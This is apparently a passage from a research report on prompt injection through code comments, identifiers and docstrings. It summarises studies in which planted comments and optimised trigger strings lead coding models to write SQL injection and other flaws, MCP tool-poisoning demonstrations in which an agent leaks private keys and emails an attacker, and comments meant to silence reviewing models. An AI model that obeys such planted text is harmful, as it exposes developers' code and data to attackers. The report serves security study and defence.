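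"Disable this check" is a harder case because the wording doesn't show what the check protects. If the programmer has asked for a faster test run and the check is a slow formatting rule, disabling it for that run is relevant to the task, probably welcome and easy to reverse. If she has asked for a faster login page and the check limits password attempts, the comment is just as relevant, but following it could have serious consequences.

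In the closest example in OpenAI's document, a user tells the assistant to follow the security instructions on a company wiki page, which include directions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrator access. The right response is to stop and ask for confirmation. A comment that the programmer never mentioned has less authority than a page the user told the assistant to follow, so the agent should certainly ask before it removes the limit on password attempts. Claude would have to consider whether a request for a faster page includes permission to weaken the login, and it plainly doesn't.

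Both approaches give the same answers in these cases. They might differ over a harmless chore, such as a comment that asks anyone who changes a function to also update the changelog. OpenAI's delegation makes the update expected behaviour, while Anthropic's approach leaves Claude to judge whether the user would want it. Most users would, so the practical difference is small.

Delegation can also be partial. In another of OpenAI's examples, a shop's assistant may adopt a customer's stored preferences about style but must ignore any that would change what it does, such as a demand for free shipping. Similarly, an agent might follow a file's comments on naming and layout but require the programmer's direct approval for anything that removes a protection or widens access.

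All of this describes what the companies want. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target, usually no more than three months ahead of what its models do, and says that its production models don't yet fully meet it. OpenAI also trains models to rank instructions by how much they should trust the source.

The rules fit agents better than completion tools. An agent can pause and ask the developer, but a completion tool has a fraction of a second to fill a gap and no convenient way to ask. It can leave out the risky part or add a warning in another comment. Even an agent can't ask about everything, because a question helps little if the developer answers yes without reading it. OpenAI warns that repeated confirmations for trivial actions may teach users to approve every request automatically.

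The exception for relevant comments is necessary, because without it an assistant would disregard notes that its user wrote for it. But an attacker can also write comments that qualify. Someone who adds a comment to a library knows what the library does and can guess what its users will ask their assistants to build, so they can easily make the comment relevant. They can make it look low-risk almost as easily if the instruction is to leave something out, such as an input check, because the omission can pass for a simplification.

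## Comments that make a model write insecure code

In 2021, a small change to one comment could determine whether GitHub Copilot's top suggestion was safe. In *Asleep at the Keyboard*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) gave Copilot a half-written Python web application and a comment describing the missing function, which had to remove an email address from a database of subscriptions. They checked the suggestions for SQL injection, a weakness that lets a visitor's input become part of a database command. They then changed one feature of the file at a time and counted the vulnerable suggestions again.

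| Change to the file | Vulnerable suggestions | Top suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 25 | Safe |
| Comment reworded, same meaning | 10 of 25 | Vulnerable |
| One verb in the comment replaced by a synonym | 9 of 25 | Vulnerable |
| Note added that something had been fixed | 9 of 25 | Vulnerable |
| Note added that an SQL injection had been fixed | 12 of 25 | Safe |
| Request for secure code added to the comment | 10 of 25 | Safe |
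| Comment deleted | 13 of 25 | Safe |
| Comment turned into a docstring | 6 of 25 | Safe |
| Secure database function added nearby | 0 of 18 | Safe |
| Insecure database function added nearby | 17 of 18 | Vulnerable |

None of the edited comments told Copilot to write insecure code, and even the request for secure code raised the number of vulnerable suggestions. Since almost every edit to the comment raised the count, the original count of 6 may have been low by chance. Misspelled words throughout the file had as large an effect as deleting the comment, with 13 vulnerable suggestions out of 23. The experiment shows that Copilot's output was sensitive to trivial changes, but 25 suggestions per version are too few to rank the comments by their effect.

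The nearby code made a much larger difference than the comments did. An example of insecure code led to insecure suggestions nearly every time, and a secure example eliminated them. Researchers therefore have to keep the surrounding code the same when they measure the effect of a comment.

### Ten open models and 700 insecure comments

Munir and colleagues tested comments that explicitly specify insecure behaviour. Each of their 700 test files was a small web application written with Flask, a Python framework, in which a visitor's input could reach a sensitive operation such as a database query. A comment labelled as a TODO, instruction or task described what to build there. The files covered ten types of weakness, including SQL injection, unsafe redirects and the disclosure of sensitive information. For comparison, the researchers used 700 ordinary Python tasks with harmless instructions.

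Ten open-weight models, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, completed every file once. The researchers used greedy decoding, which means that the model always produces the token it rates most probable, and allowed up to 500 new tokens. Five detectors then checked each completion:

- Bandit, a static analysis tool for Python
- a program that traces user input to dangerous operations
- a set of hand-written patterns for insecure code
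- a search for exposed passwords and keys
- Phi-3, a small language model, as a judge

Each finding had a severity from 1 (low) to 4 (critical). The vulnerable-output rate is the share of completions with at least one finding of severity 2 (medium) or higher. It ranged from 77.4 to 92.3 percent for the files with insecure comments and from 1.7 to 5.1 percent for the ordinary tasks. Depending on the model, 86.2 to 91.0 percent of the vulnerable completions for the files with insecure comments had at least one finding of high or critical severity.

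Munir and colleagues summarize the contrast with two measures. With VRᴹ for the rate with insecure comments and VRᴮ for the rate on ordinary tasks, the malicious susceptibility shift (MSS) and the relative susceptibility ratio (RSR) are

MSS = VRᴹ − VRᴮ

RSR = VRᴹ / VRᴮ

For Granite-4.0-H-Micro, a model from IBM with 3 billion parameters, the two rates were 84.1 and 1.7 percent, which match 589 and 12 vulnerable completions out of 700. The shift is therefore 577/700, or 82.4 percentage points, and the ratio is 589/12, or 49.1. (Dividing the rounded percentages gives 49.5.)

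The shift is more useful than the ratio for comparing these models, because the ratio depends heavily on the few weaknesses in the ordinary tasks. If the detectors had found 14 of these instead of 12, the ratio would have dropped from 49 to 42, while the shift would barely have changed. The ratio can also make the better model look worse. The base version of the same model wrote vulnerable code more often in both conditions, at 92.3 and 4.4 percent, but its ratio was only 20.8.

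### Where the behaviour arises

Granite-4.0-H-Micro is one of three models that Munir and colleagues tested both as a base model and after instruction tuning. The two versions of each model share their initial training, so comparing them can show whether instruction tuning causes the behaviour.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version | Decrease (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7B | 87.7% | 85.0% | 2.7 |
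| Qwen2.5, 7B | 88.4% | 84.7% | 3.7 |
| Granite-4.0-H-Micro, 3B | 92.3% | 84.1% | 8.1 |

The decreases are calculated from unrounded rates. In all three pairs, the base version wrote vulnerable code slightly more often than the instruction-tuned version, so the behaviour is already present after pretraining, the initial training in which a model learns to predict text. This fits the explanation that models learn to match code to its comments because doing so improves their predictions.

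Munir and colleagues compared pairs of finished models and didn't change the training data, so they can't tell whether TODO comments, ordinary descriptions or something else in pretraining produced the habit. The prompt format also differed slightly within the pairs. The tuned models received the task in their usual chat format, and the base models received it as plain text under headings.

Across the ten models, the rate of vulnerable code showed no clear relationship with size. CodeLlama, the largest with 13 billion parameters, wrote vulnerable code in 77.6 percent of cases, about as often as StarCoderBase, which has 7 billion. Models specialized for code did no better than general ones. Within this group, a developer would gain little by choosing a larger model or one with more training in following instructions.

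### What the rates leave open

The prompt told the models to complete the TODOs, so the user had delegated authority to the comments, in the sense used in OpenAI's rules. The user did so much more explicitly than by asking for a feature in a project that happens to contain comments. The prompt also asked for only the finished code, which left little room for a warning.

A careful model should still object to some of these requests, such as the one for a web page that runs any program a visitor names. The rates are good evidence that these models rarely object, but not that they fail to tell a stranger's comment from the developer's.

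The ordinary tasks are also a poor baseline, because most of them gave a model few opportunities to write a vulnerability. A program that sorts a list without using a database can't contain an SQL injection. Models write far more vulnerable code on security-sensitive tasks, even without an attacker. In the main part of their study, which covered many types of weakness, Pearce and colleagues found vulnerable code in about 44 percent of Copilot's suggestions. If Granite-4.0-H-Micro had a baseline of 44 percent on the Flask files, its shift would be 40 points instead of 82, and its ratio 1.9 instead of 49. This shows how strongly both measures depend on the choice of ordinary tasks, though Copilot's rate in 2021 isn't an estimate for Granite. Munir and colleagues acknowledge that their ratio combines the effect of the comment with the effect of the task.

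The detectors also count any weakness of medium severity or higher, even one that the comment didn't call for. Some findings may therefore come from the surrounding code, which already passes a visitor's input to a risky place. The hand-written patterns might also favour the kinds of code that the comments request. Without those patterns, the rates fell to between 62 and 79 percent for eight models and between 46 and 54 percent for StarCoderBase and CodeLlama, while the ordinary tasks stayed between 2 and 5 percent. The gap is still large without the patterns, although its exact size depends on them.

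The researchers also checked by hand that the completions implemented the requested task, and ran some of them. The high rates are therefore unlikely to come from broken or irrelevant code.

### An experiment that would isolate the comment

A better test would give a model the same unfinished file twice and change only the comment. For example, the file could contain a function that looks up a customer's order, which a model can write with either a safe or an unsafe database query. In one version, a neutral comment would describe the lookup. In the other, a comment of similar length would describe it and also call for the unsafe query. The developer would ask for the function without mentioning any comments.

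Let vᵢ be 1 if the completion of file i contains the weakness named in the planted comment, and 0 if it doesn't. Over N files, the effect of the comment is

(1/N) · Σᵢ [vᵢ(planted) − vᵢ(neutral)]

Suppose a model completes each of 100 files twice, once with the planted comment and once with a neutral one. It writes the weakness both times in 60 files, only with the planted comment in 25, only with the neutral comment in 5, and neither time in 10. The rate of weak code with the planted comment is 85 percent, close to the rates that Munir and colleagues measured. But the rate with the neutral comment is 65 percent, so the planted comment accounts for only 20 points. Comparing the 85 percent with a 3 percent rate on ordinary tasks would make the difference look like 82 points.

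To measure whether a model treats instructions from strangers differently, an experiment would also have to vary their source. The same unsafe instruction could appear in the developer's request, in a comment in her own file, and in a comment in an imported library that the assistant labels as outside material. If the model follows it equally often in all three places, the source doesn't affect its compliance. The test should also include harmless comments, such as one about naming or sorting, because a model that ignores every comment would appear secure but be less useful.

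Munir and colleagues considered a paired design but rejected it for two reasons. They had written the ordinary tasks independently, so no matching versions of the Flask files existed. Their detectors would also have flagged risky code around the comment in both versions of a file, which would have hidden part of the comment's effect. A good paired experiment therefore needs a separate check for each file that detects only the weakness requested in the comment. Each file must also allow a safe solution, which rules out TODOs for features that are insecure however a model builds them.

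### Trigger strings in code completion

An earlier study, *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion* (Jenko, Mündler and colleagues, 2024), came closer to this design by testing the same tasks with and without an added comment. Its attack, INSEC, inserts a short comment directly above the line the model is about to complete. Every task had both a secure and an insecure solution. The tasks covered 16 types of weakness in five programming languages, with four test tasks per type and 100 completions per task. A completion counted as vulnerable if CodeQL, a static analysis tool, found the targeted weakness. The researchers checked 50 of CodeQL's findings by hand and confirmed 98 percent.

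The tests covered StarCoder-3B, three sizes of StarCoder2, CodeLlama-7B, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and the version of GitHub Copilot available in June 2024. The inserted comment raised the share of vulnerable code by about 50 percentage points on average. For GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, the share rose from 22 percent to 73 percent in one comparison and to 76 percent in another. Because the tasks were the same with and without the comment, this increase is much better evidence of a comment's effect than the contrast between Flask files and ordinary tasks.

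The search for each comment needed only the model's answers and ranked candidates by how often they led to vulnerable completions. For GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, it cost at most $5.80 per type of weakness. The resulting comments were usually five tokens long and mixed words, code and unusual characters. Most made little sense to a human.

Some of INSEC's comments were partly or entirely readable. In one case, the search started from a plain instruction to use an encryption key that is too short. CodeLlama-7B already followed it every time, so the search left it unchanged. For a weakness in file access, a readable instruction worked on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct in 65 percent of completions, and adding meaningless tokens increased this to 96 percent. INSEC therefore falls between a planted instruction and a trigger string. Some of its success comes from the model following a readable instruction,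 and the search adds an effect that the comment's wording doesn't explain.

The attacked models still wrote working programs. GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and Copilot passed nearly as many functional tests as before, and the other models' scores fell by less than 22 percent in relative terms. A developer who checks only whether the program works would probably not notice the attack.

The attacker in this study has much more control than someone who posts a code snippet. Jenko and colleagues demonstrated INSEC with a malicious code-editor plug-in that adds the comment to every request before it reaches Copilot. The plug-in always puts the comment in the best position and never displays it on the developer's screen. The researchers point out that such a plug-in can also run any command with the user's permissions, so its author could do a great deal of damage without a language model. INSEC shows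 how strongly a comment can affect completion under ideal conditions for the attacker, but not how often a comment in a shared file would succeed.

Comments optimized for one model also worked on another, though less well. Those developed on StarCoder-3B and CodeLlama-7B raised the share of vulnerable code from GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct from 22 percent to 55 and 59 percent, respectively. An attacker might therefore prepare a comment without knowing which model the victim uses, but would still have to get it into the right place.

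### Trigger strings in borrowed code

Posting a comment on a public website requires less access. *Inducing Vulnerable Code Generation in LLM Coding Assistants* (Zeng, Go and colleagues, 2025) examines this route with an attack called HACKODE, in which someone answers a programming question with correct code and adds a trigger string in a comment. An assistant that looks up the answer then writes a slightly altered version with a flaw. In one example, the original code copies the right number of values into a block of memory, but the assistant's version copies one too many, which can let an attacker overwrite other data.

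The researchers used 35 questions from Stack Overflow that the models couldn't solve without outside help. They tested four open models, Llama2-7b, Mistral-7b, CodeLlama-7b and StarChat2-15b, because the researchers' search uses a model's weights to estimate which token changes would make the flawed code more likely. The search then tries those changes on differently worded requests. An attack succeeded if the model's answer contained the specific flaw the attacker had chosen. This criterion is stricter than Munir and colleagues', since an unrelated weakness doesn't count.

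HACKODE succeeded for 84.29 percent of question-model combinations. On an assistant built with ChatChat, software that retrieves answers from Stack Overflow, the reported success rate was 75.92 percent, the average of 82.14 percent with Mistral-7b and 69.70 percent with CodeLlama-7b. These two rates fit 23 successes out of 28 and 23 out of 33, counting only the questions for which the attack had already worked in the laboratory. Out of all 35 questions, the success rate would be about 66 percent for both models.

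New wording reduced the effect as well. When the researchers tried each successful string with five new combinations of request, instructions and format, it worked in 58 percent of the trials on average. Only 38 percent of the strings worked all five times. The average is more relevant to a developer who asks one question in her own words.

Zeng and colleagues put the altered answers on local web pages for the assistant to search instead of posting them on Stack Overflow. This was responsible, but it left out one difficult step of a real attack. The malicious answer would have to rank highly enough for an assistant to retrieve it, and other users could notice a comment full of odd characters and remove it. The strings averaged 33 tokens, which is a small part of the text the model received but would be conspicuous to anyone reading the code.

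The comments may also work partly by giving the model something to copy. The search starts from random symbols mixed with the small difference between the correct code and the flawed version, so the final string can contain a fragment of the flaw. The model may repeat that fragment, as it may repeat a defect in commented-out code.

On Mistral-7b, the attack succeeded for 80 percent of the questions with the trigger string in a comment, but for only 11.43 percent (4 of 35) with the string in a variable name. Programming languages allow only certain characters in names, so the search for a string had fewer options. The comparison covers trigger strings and provides little evidence about names that mislead a model through their ordinary meaning.

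### Plain instructions and the position of the comment

In *Context-Based Adversarial Attacks on AI Code Generators*, Del Orbe, Hastings and Vaidyan (2026) tested readable text on two commercial models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, and two open ones, CodeT5+ and CodeLlama-7B. They ran 2,800 trials on five types of weakness, including SQL injection and passwords written into the code. A quarter of the trials used neutral prompts. The others added a direct instruction in a comment, a hint that security didn't matter for this code, or an insecure example. A trial counted as a success if static analysis tools and pattern checks found the output vulnerable. The researchers also reviewed 15 percent of the outputs by hand.

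Direct instructions worked in every trial on GPT-3.5-Turbo and in 80 percent of trials on GPT-4, but in only 20 percent on each of the open models. Hints worked on GPT-4 in 10 percent of trials, and neither commercial model wrote a detected vulnerability in response to neutral prompts. Del Orbe and colleagues suggest that training in following instructions may have made the commercial models more likely to obey insecure ones, although they didn't test this. In the study by Munir and colleagues, however, tuning slightly lowered the rate in all three pairs.

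The headline result is that vulnerable output rose from 3.5 to 37.4 percent, a factor of 10.7. Both percentages are simple averages over the four models, even though GPT-4 had 300 trials and each open model had 1,000. Weighting the published rates by the number of trials gives 5.0 and 31.2 percent, a factor of about 6.

The paper's figures are also inconsistent. The overall rate for GPT-4 with adversarial text is 40 percent, but its rates average 33 percent across the three kinds of text and 26 percent across the five types of weakness. Both averages should equal the overall rate because the trials were divided equally. The gap between 80 percent for direct instructions and 10 percent for hints is large enough that the basic pattern may well be real, but the exact figures aren't reliable.

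The studies also disagree about whether the position of a comment matters. Del Orbe and colleagues report that text placed 10 to 50 tokens before the function to be written succeeded 62.1 percent of the time, and text more than 300 tokens away 22.7 percent. Jenko and colleagues tried seven positions and got the best combination of vulnerable and working code from the line directly above the completion. Munir and colleagues moved their comments to the top, middle and bottom of 30 files and found no significant difference. DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct wrote vulnerable code in 80 to 87 percent of cases and Qwen2.5-Instruct in 70 to 77 percent.

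The prompt may explain the disagreement. Munir and colleagues told the models to find the marked comments and complete them, so distance had little chance to affect the results. With 30 files per position, their test could also have missed a moderate effect. In ordinary completion, where the request doesn't mention comments, a planted instruction is probably more dangerous close to the cursor than far from it.

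### Old models and untested new ones

By October 2026, newer models had replaced all those tested in the INSEC and HACKODE experiments and in the study by Del Orbe and colleagues, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, StarCoder, CodeLlama, Llama 2 and the 2021 and 2024 versions of Copilot. Most of the models that Munir and colleagues tested are also old, and the newest family among them is Granite 4.0. The results still matter to anyone who runs one of the open models. Zeng and colleagues note that many companies prefer to run such models on their own machines because they worry about leaking private code.

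Munir and colleagues tested only open models, so that others could reproduce every result, and included no frontier models (the most capable available). The lack of a trend between 3 and 13 billion parameters is weak evidence about far larger models, which also receive much more safety training.

Newer models could be more or less vulnerable to these comments. A more capable model is more likely to recognize that a comment calls for a vulnerability, and it may have learned to give outside text less authority. But it is also better at carrying out instructions, including bad ones. Jenko and colleagues found that stronger models kept more of their functional accuracy under attack, so their insecure code works better and is harder to notice. They warned that future models might be even more vulnerable, but their measurements don't show that stronger models write insecure code more often.

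Results from code review don't settle the question either. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026), a paper on finding vulnerabilities, describes state-of-the-art models as resilient to adversarial comments, but a model that can find a flaw in finished code may still write one when a comment specifies it. Munir and colleagues consider tests on a few commercially hosted models the most useful extension of their work, and the paired design would make those tests more informative.

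## Misleading names, and docstrings that programs use

A team that distrusts the comments in a file can delete them from the copy it gives to a model without changing the program. Every function and variable needs a name, so the team can only replace names, and has to make the same replacement wherever other code uses the old name. Docstrings are easy to remove, but some programs read them while running and may behave differently, or stop working, without them.

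A comment stays in the file where someone wrote it, but a function's name also appears in every file that calls the function. A model completing one of those other files may receive the name without the function's code.

### A name that contradicts its function

```python
def newest_first(years):
    return sorted(years)
```

Python's `sorted` puts the smallest number first, so `newest_first([2025, 2026, 2024])` returns `[2024, 2025, 2026]`, with the oldest year first. The name is misleading, and the harm it does depends on what the developer asks for.

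If she asks what the function returns for those three years, a model that works through the one line of code will answer correctly, whatever the function is called. If she asks for code that displays the latest year, the model may well write `newest_first(years)[0]`, which gives 2024. It could avoid this mistake by checking the function's body if that is in its context. If the context has only a line that imports the function from another file, the name is the only evidence, and relying on it is reasonable.

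If she asks the model to repair the function, the name may be a more reliable guide than the code. Somebody presumably wanted the newest year first, so the right repair is to reverse the sort. Changing every name to a neutral label before analysis, a defence discussed later, would remove this clue along with the false one.

### What models lose without names

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) write in *When Names Disappear* that code conveys meaning through its structure, which determines what the program does, and its names, which indicate what the programmer was trying to achieve. They changed the names but not the structure, and measured how much worse four models (GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder 480B, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick) became at describing programs and predicting their output.

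In one example, GPT-4o recognized a Python class as the game Minesweeper and described its rules. After the researchers replaced the names, it described line by line how the code updates a grid and never mentioned a game. GPT-4o also graded all the summaries against reference descriptions, out of 100. Its own score for summarizing whole classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7 without meaningful names. Of the four models, DeepSeek V3 lost the least, falling from 87.7 to 76.7. On competition programs, where a typical variable name has two letters, the models lost only about 3 points on average.

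The summaries don't prove that the models read code badly. A human would also struggle to recognize Minesweeper in a grid of numbers with meaningless labels, because some of the information in the reference appears only in the names.

Predicting output is a stricter test, since renaming doesn't change what a program outputs. Le and colleagues used 37 complex classes and 96 complex competition programs, and renamed everything in four ways. With the original names, the four models averaged 85.1 percent on the classes and 90.4 percent on the competition programs. The table shows the average change across the models, calculated from the published scores.

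| New names | Classes (percentage points) | Competition programs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered labels, such as `var1` | −3.7 | −7.0 |
| Strings that look alike | −9.3 | −14.1 |
| Words from an unrelated field | −1.8 | −9.4 |
| Names that imply the wrong behaviour | −4.0 | −3.2 |

False names did less damage than names that were hard to tell apart. A model can usually still follow the addition in a function whose name suggests that it finds the largest number. Look-alike names make it harder to track which value is which. The small differences in the column for classes may be due to chance, because a single class is worth 2.7 points.

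Memorization explains part of the decline. The researchers gave the programs new inputs that changed the correct outputs. Llama 4 Maverick still gave the old output for nine competition programs with their original names, but for only five with look-alike names and three with misleading ones. It had apparently seen these programs with their answers before and recognized them partly by their names. Renaming can therefore lower a model's score by preventing it from recalling a memorized answer, even if the new names don't confuse it about the code.

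*How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?* (2023) describes an earlier case study in which ChatGPT correctly explained a solution to a programming puzzle, but couldn't usefully review it once the researchers had renamed its variables and functions and added dummy code. Because they made both changes at once, the case study can't separate the effect of the names from that of the dummy code.

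### What the 23.2 percent in CodeCrash measures

CodeCrash, the benchmark behind the earlier results on false comments, has a headline figure for predicting output. Lam and colleagues report an average drop of 23.2 percent across seventeen models. This isn't the effect of misleading text alone. It is a weighted average of four relative losses:

½ · 24.6 + ⅛ · 24.1 + ⅛ · 23.6 + ¼ · 19.7 = 23.2

The 24.6 percent loss, which has half the weight, comes from three structural changes made together: giving everything a neutral name, rewriting conditions in a roundabout but equivalent form, and adding code that never affects the result. The other losses come from false comments (24.1 percent), false print commands (23.6 percent) and plausible but wrong hints in comments (19.7 percent). All four losses are relative, so a model that falls from 60 to 46 percent correct has lost about 23 percent. None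 of the tests used false names or measured docstrings separately.

Lam and colleagues did measure neutral renaming by itself, and its effect varied between programs. Of the 1,279 questions, 800 concern short programs that a language model generated, in which the function is named `f`. Renaming reduced accuracy on these by 2.4 percentage points. The other 479 concern 85 solutions that people submitted to LeetCode, a website for programming exercises. These have meaningful names, and renaming reduced accuracy by 8.2 points. Across both sets, dead code reduced accuracy by 6.5 points and rewritten conditions by 1.6. *TREAT (2025)*, which reuses CodeCrash in a framework for evaluating code models, combines the three structural changes into a single test, so it doesn't isolate the effect of names either.

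Some of the more accurate models lost the most from renaming. On the LeetCode questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 16.8 points and DeepSeek-V3 lost 16.4, while Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was much less accurate before renaming, lost 0.4. Better models may rely more on names. They may also have memorized more LeetCode solutions, which would fit what Le and colleagues found with changed inputs.

Misleading text doesn't lower scores on every task. When models had to find an input that would produce a given output, false comments slightly raised the average score. Several inputs can be correct, and the comments suggested shortcuts that happened to lead to one of them. The wrong hints still lowered accuracy on this task by 20 percent in relative terms.

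Working through the program step by step reduced the average loss in predicting output from 23.2 to 13.8 percent. Lam and colleagues also tested three models trained to reason at length before answering: o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. All three answered more than 90 percent of the unaltered questions correctly. On both sets of programs, false comments reduced their accuracy more than similar falsehoods in print commands did. On the LeetCode questions, false comments lowered the score of o3-mini at its high-effort setting by 5.6 points, and false print commands lowered it by 0.6. Lam and colleagues interpret this as a remaining bias towards treating comments as authoritative. For the ordinary models, it made little difference on average whether the falsehoods were in comments or print commands.

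Plausible wrong hints affected the three models very differently. At high effort, o3-mini's score on the LeetCode questions fell from 100 to 71.6 percent, while DeepSeek-R1's fell by less than one point. QwQ-32B lost only about one point but used more than twice as many tokens. In four cases it worked out the right answer, came across the false hint, and went back and forth between them for more than 32,000 tokens. A false comment can make a model slow and expensive to run even when the final answer is correct.

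Telling a model to ignore comments helped little unless it also reasoned step by step. With false comments in the LeetCode programs, DeepSeek-V3 scored 39.7 percent when it answered directly and 41.8 percent with the instruction. With step-by-step reasoning, the instruction raised its score from 70.2 to 82.1 percent, still 10 points below its score on clean code. A developer can't sensibly tell a model to ignore names, because it needs names to follow a value from one line to the next.

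### Ordinary renames that lead to bugs

The names in these experiments would look odd to anyone who read the code. In *XOXO*, Štorek, Gupta et al. (2025) searched for renames that a colleague might accept. Their attacker, who can commit changes to a shared project, renames something in it without changing what the program does. When another developer later asks a coding assistant for something else, the assistant includes the renamed code in its context and writes code that is wrong or insecure.

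The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2. Each prompt contained a task and three solved problems as context, and a search program tried different names. For an average of 83.67 percent of the tasks a model had originally solved, the search found names that made the new solution fail at least one test. For 52.26 percent of a smaller set of security tasks, it found names that led the model to write working but vulnerable code. The vulnerable programs in the case studies left out a check that the original solution had included, so they contained nothing conspicuously wrong.

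These rates show how often a persistent search succeeds, and a randomly chosen rename would succeed much less often. Finding a bug took between 20 and about 500 queries on average, depending on the model and task, and finding a vulnerability took thousands. Any failed test counted as a bug, so the attacker didn't choose what went wrong. That probably explains much of why names worked so much more often here than in Zeng and colleagues' experiment, which required one particular flaw. An unguided search did nearly as well as one that looked for names that lowered the model's confidence. Li and colleagues found that even harmless spelling changes can flip an answer, so an attacker who can try many names only has to keep one that makes the answer wrong.

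Štorek and colleagues also made the attack easier by prompting the models to follow the naming conventions and style of the surrounding code, which made that code more influential. The attacker must reproduce the victim's context well enough to test names in advance, and the researchers don't guarantee that a name that works in one context will work in another.

The attack worked on a real product, GitHub Copilot. In a Python web project, renaming one variable changed Copilot's suggestion for a search feature from a safe database query to one open to SQL injection. The result was consistent over several sessions and persisted when the variable was in another file. The researchers reported it to GitHub and believe this specific case no longer works.

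Such a rename can be entirely accurate, and it contains no instruction. It most resembles a trigger string, but it consists of words that programmers use. A filter for meaningless characters would miss it, and a reviewer who checked every name against the code might find nothing wrong.

### How a docstring becomes a tool description

A docstring can reach a model even if the model never opens the file. Coding agents and chat assistants often call tools, which are functions that a program makes available to them. Many tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard in which a server offers tools and a client, such as a coding agent, connects to it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools*, a page of documentation for the standard's Python library, describes how an ordinary function becomes a tool. In outline, the process has five steps:

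1. A programmer writes a function with a docstring and adds a line above it that marks it as a tool.
2. The library takes the tool's name from the function's name, its description from the docstring, and its permitted arguments from the type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value each argument should be.
3. When a client connects and asks what is available, the server sends this information.
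4. The client puts the names and descriptions into the model's context.
5. The model chooses a tool and supplies the arguments, the function runs, and its result goes back into the context.

The discount function from the start of this report would look like this as a tool:

```python
@mcp.tool()
def price_after_discount(prices: list[float], discount: float) -> float:
    """Return the total of the prices, less the discount."""
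    # discount is a fraction: 0.2 means 20 percent off
    total = sum(prices)
    return total * (1 - discount)
```

The model receives the function's name, the sentence in the docstring, and the information that `discount` is a number, but not the comment or the arithmetic. If a user asks for 20 percent off, the model may therefore pass 20 instead of 0.2. The programmer can prevent this by moving the comment into the docstring or by adding a description to the argument, which the library also passes to the model.

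A model can check a docstring against the code beneath it in a source file, but when the docstring is used as a tool description, the model sees only the description and can't tell whether it is false before calling the tool. The description is also meant to influence the model. LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, likewise uses the docstring as the tool's description by default, to help the model understand when to use the tool. An honest author can therefore include instructions, such as when to prefer this tool to another.

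Deleting the docstring would leave the model with less information for choosing a tool, and in some frameworks it could break the program. An early version of LangChain required every function used as a tool to have a docstring. Renaming the function also has consequences, because the model calls the tool by the function's name.

Programmers can write a separate description for the model, but it doesn't always replace the whole docstring. In FastMCP, another Python framework, it replaces the docstring as the tool's description, but descriptions of individual arguments can still come from the docstring. A reviewer who reads only the separate description may miss some of the text that reaches the model.

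### Poisoned tool descriptions

In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated a "tool poisoning attack", in which an attacker plants an instruction in a tool's description (*MCP Security Notification*, 2025). The company tested the attack on Cursor, whose coding agent can connect to MCP servers. The test tool appeared to add two numbers, but its docstring contained unrelated instructions. When the user asked for a sum, the agent read private files, including login keys, and sent their contents to the server as an extra argument.

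Cursor did ask the user to approve the call. Its dialog showed the tool's name but not the full input, so the user couldn't see that the call contained a private key.

In another experiment, the agent had access to a trusted server for sending email and a malicious server with a harmless-looking tool. The malicious tool's description contained instructions for using the email tool. The agent sent emails to the attacker, although the user had named a different recipient. The malicious tool never had to run, because its description was in the context whenever the agent chose what to do.

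A malicious server can also change a description after the user has approved it. Invariant Labs calls this a "rug pull" and compares it to software packages whose authors add harmful code in a later version.

The experiments show that the attack worked on Cursor at that time. Invariant Labs gives no number of attempts or success rate, so the experiments don't show how reliably the attack worked or how other models would have responded. The company also sold tools for protecting agents and promoted them in the same notice. The threat is limited because the user has to connect to a malicious server. If that server is a program installed on the user's own machine, its author could probably read the files without a model. The attack is more useful to someone who runs a remote server, because that server normally has no access to the user's files and the agent does.

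The programmer and blogger Simon Willison traced these attacks to the general weakness behind prompt injection, which is that language models trust any convincing text they receive. He warned against combining private data, untrusted instructions and a way to send data out. An agent with access to local files and a stranger's server has all three.

Invariant Labs recommended that clients show users the full descriptions, restrict what can pass between servers, and store a checksum of each description (a short code that changes if the text does). A checksum would reveal later changes, but not that a description was already malicious when the user approved it. The notice lists Cursor, Anthropic and OpenAI as affected but contains no reply from any of them.

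The protocol's developers have explicitly considered a related problem with annotations, which are short labels a tool can have in addition to its description. For example, a server could label a tool as read-only when it deletes files. According to a March 2026 blog post (Model Context Protocol, 2026), one contributor wanted clients to ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. Under the developers' compromise, clients must treat annotations as untrusted hints by default but may decide how much weight to give them. A client can ignore a tool's annotations and still use the tool, but ignoring its description is harder because the model needs some account of what the tool does.

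A client could instead limit a description's authority to its own tool, so that text about adding numbers can't affect where emails go. This limit would have applied to the email experiment, but the boundary isn't always clear, since a legitimate description might instruct the model to search a catalogue with one tool before placing an order with another.

The July 2026 edition of the specification leaves much of the protection to the client. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), models can discover and call tools automatically, and there "SHOULD" always be a human in the loop for safety. In technical standards, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation, not a requirement. In the 2025 Cursor case, the user approved the call but could not see what it would send.

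## Comments aimed at automated code review

An attacker who submits a flawed or malicious program for review can add comments meant to keep the reviewing model from reporting the problem. In one experiment on security flaws, such comments had no reliable effect. In another, on malicious scripts, detection was considerably lower with the comments, but controlling for file size removes most of that difference.

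### One hundred flawed programs

Thornton wrote 100 short programs, 50 in Python, 30 in JavaScript and 20 in Java, each with one known vulnerability. Most were 15 to 60 lines long. Each program came in several versions with identical code but different comments:

- no comments
- accurate comments, including warnings about the vulnerability
- neutral comments that don't mention security
- misleading descriptions
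- adversarial comments, which claim that someone has audited the code and order the reviewer not to report the flaw
- for 30 of the programs, the three more elaborate kinds described earlier (invented reviews, distraction and appeals to real standards)

Five commercial and three open models reviewed the programs, for a total of 9,366 evaluations. The commercial models did so under three sets of standing instructions. The table compares results with adversarial comments to results with no comments, under the plainest instructions. "Lost" counts flaws a model found only without the comments, and "gained" counts flaws it found only with them.

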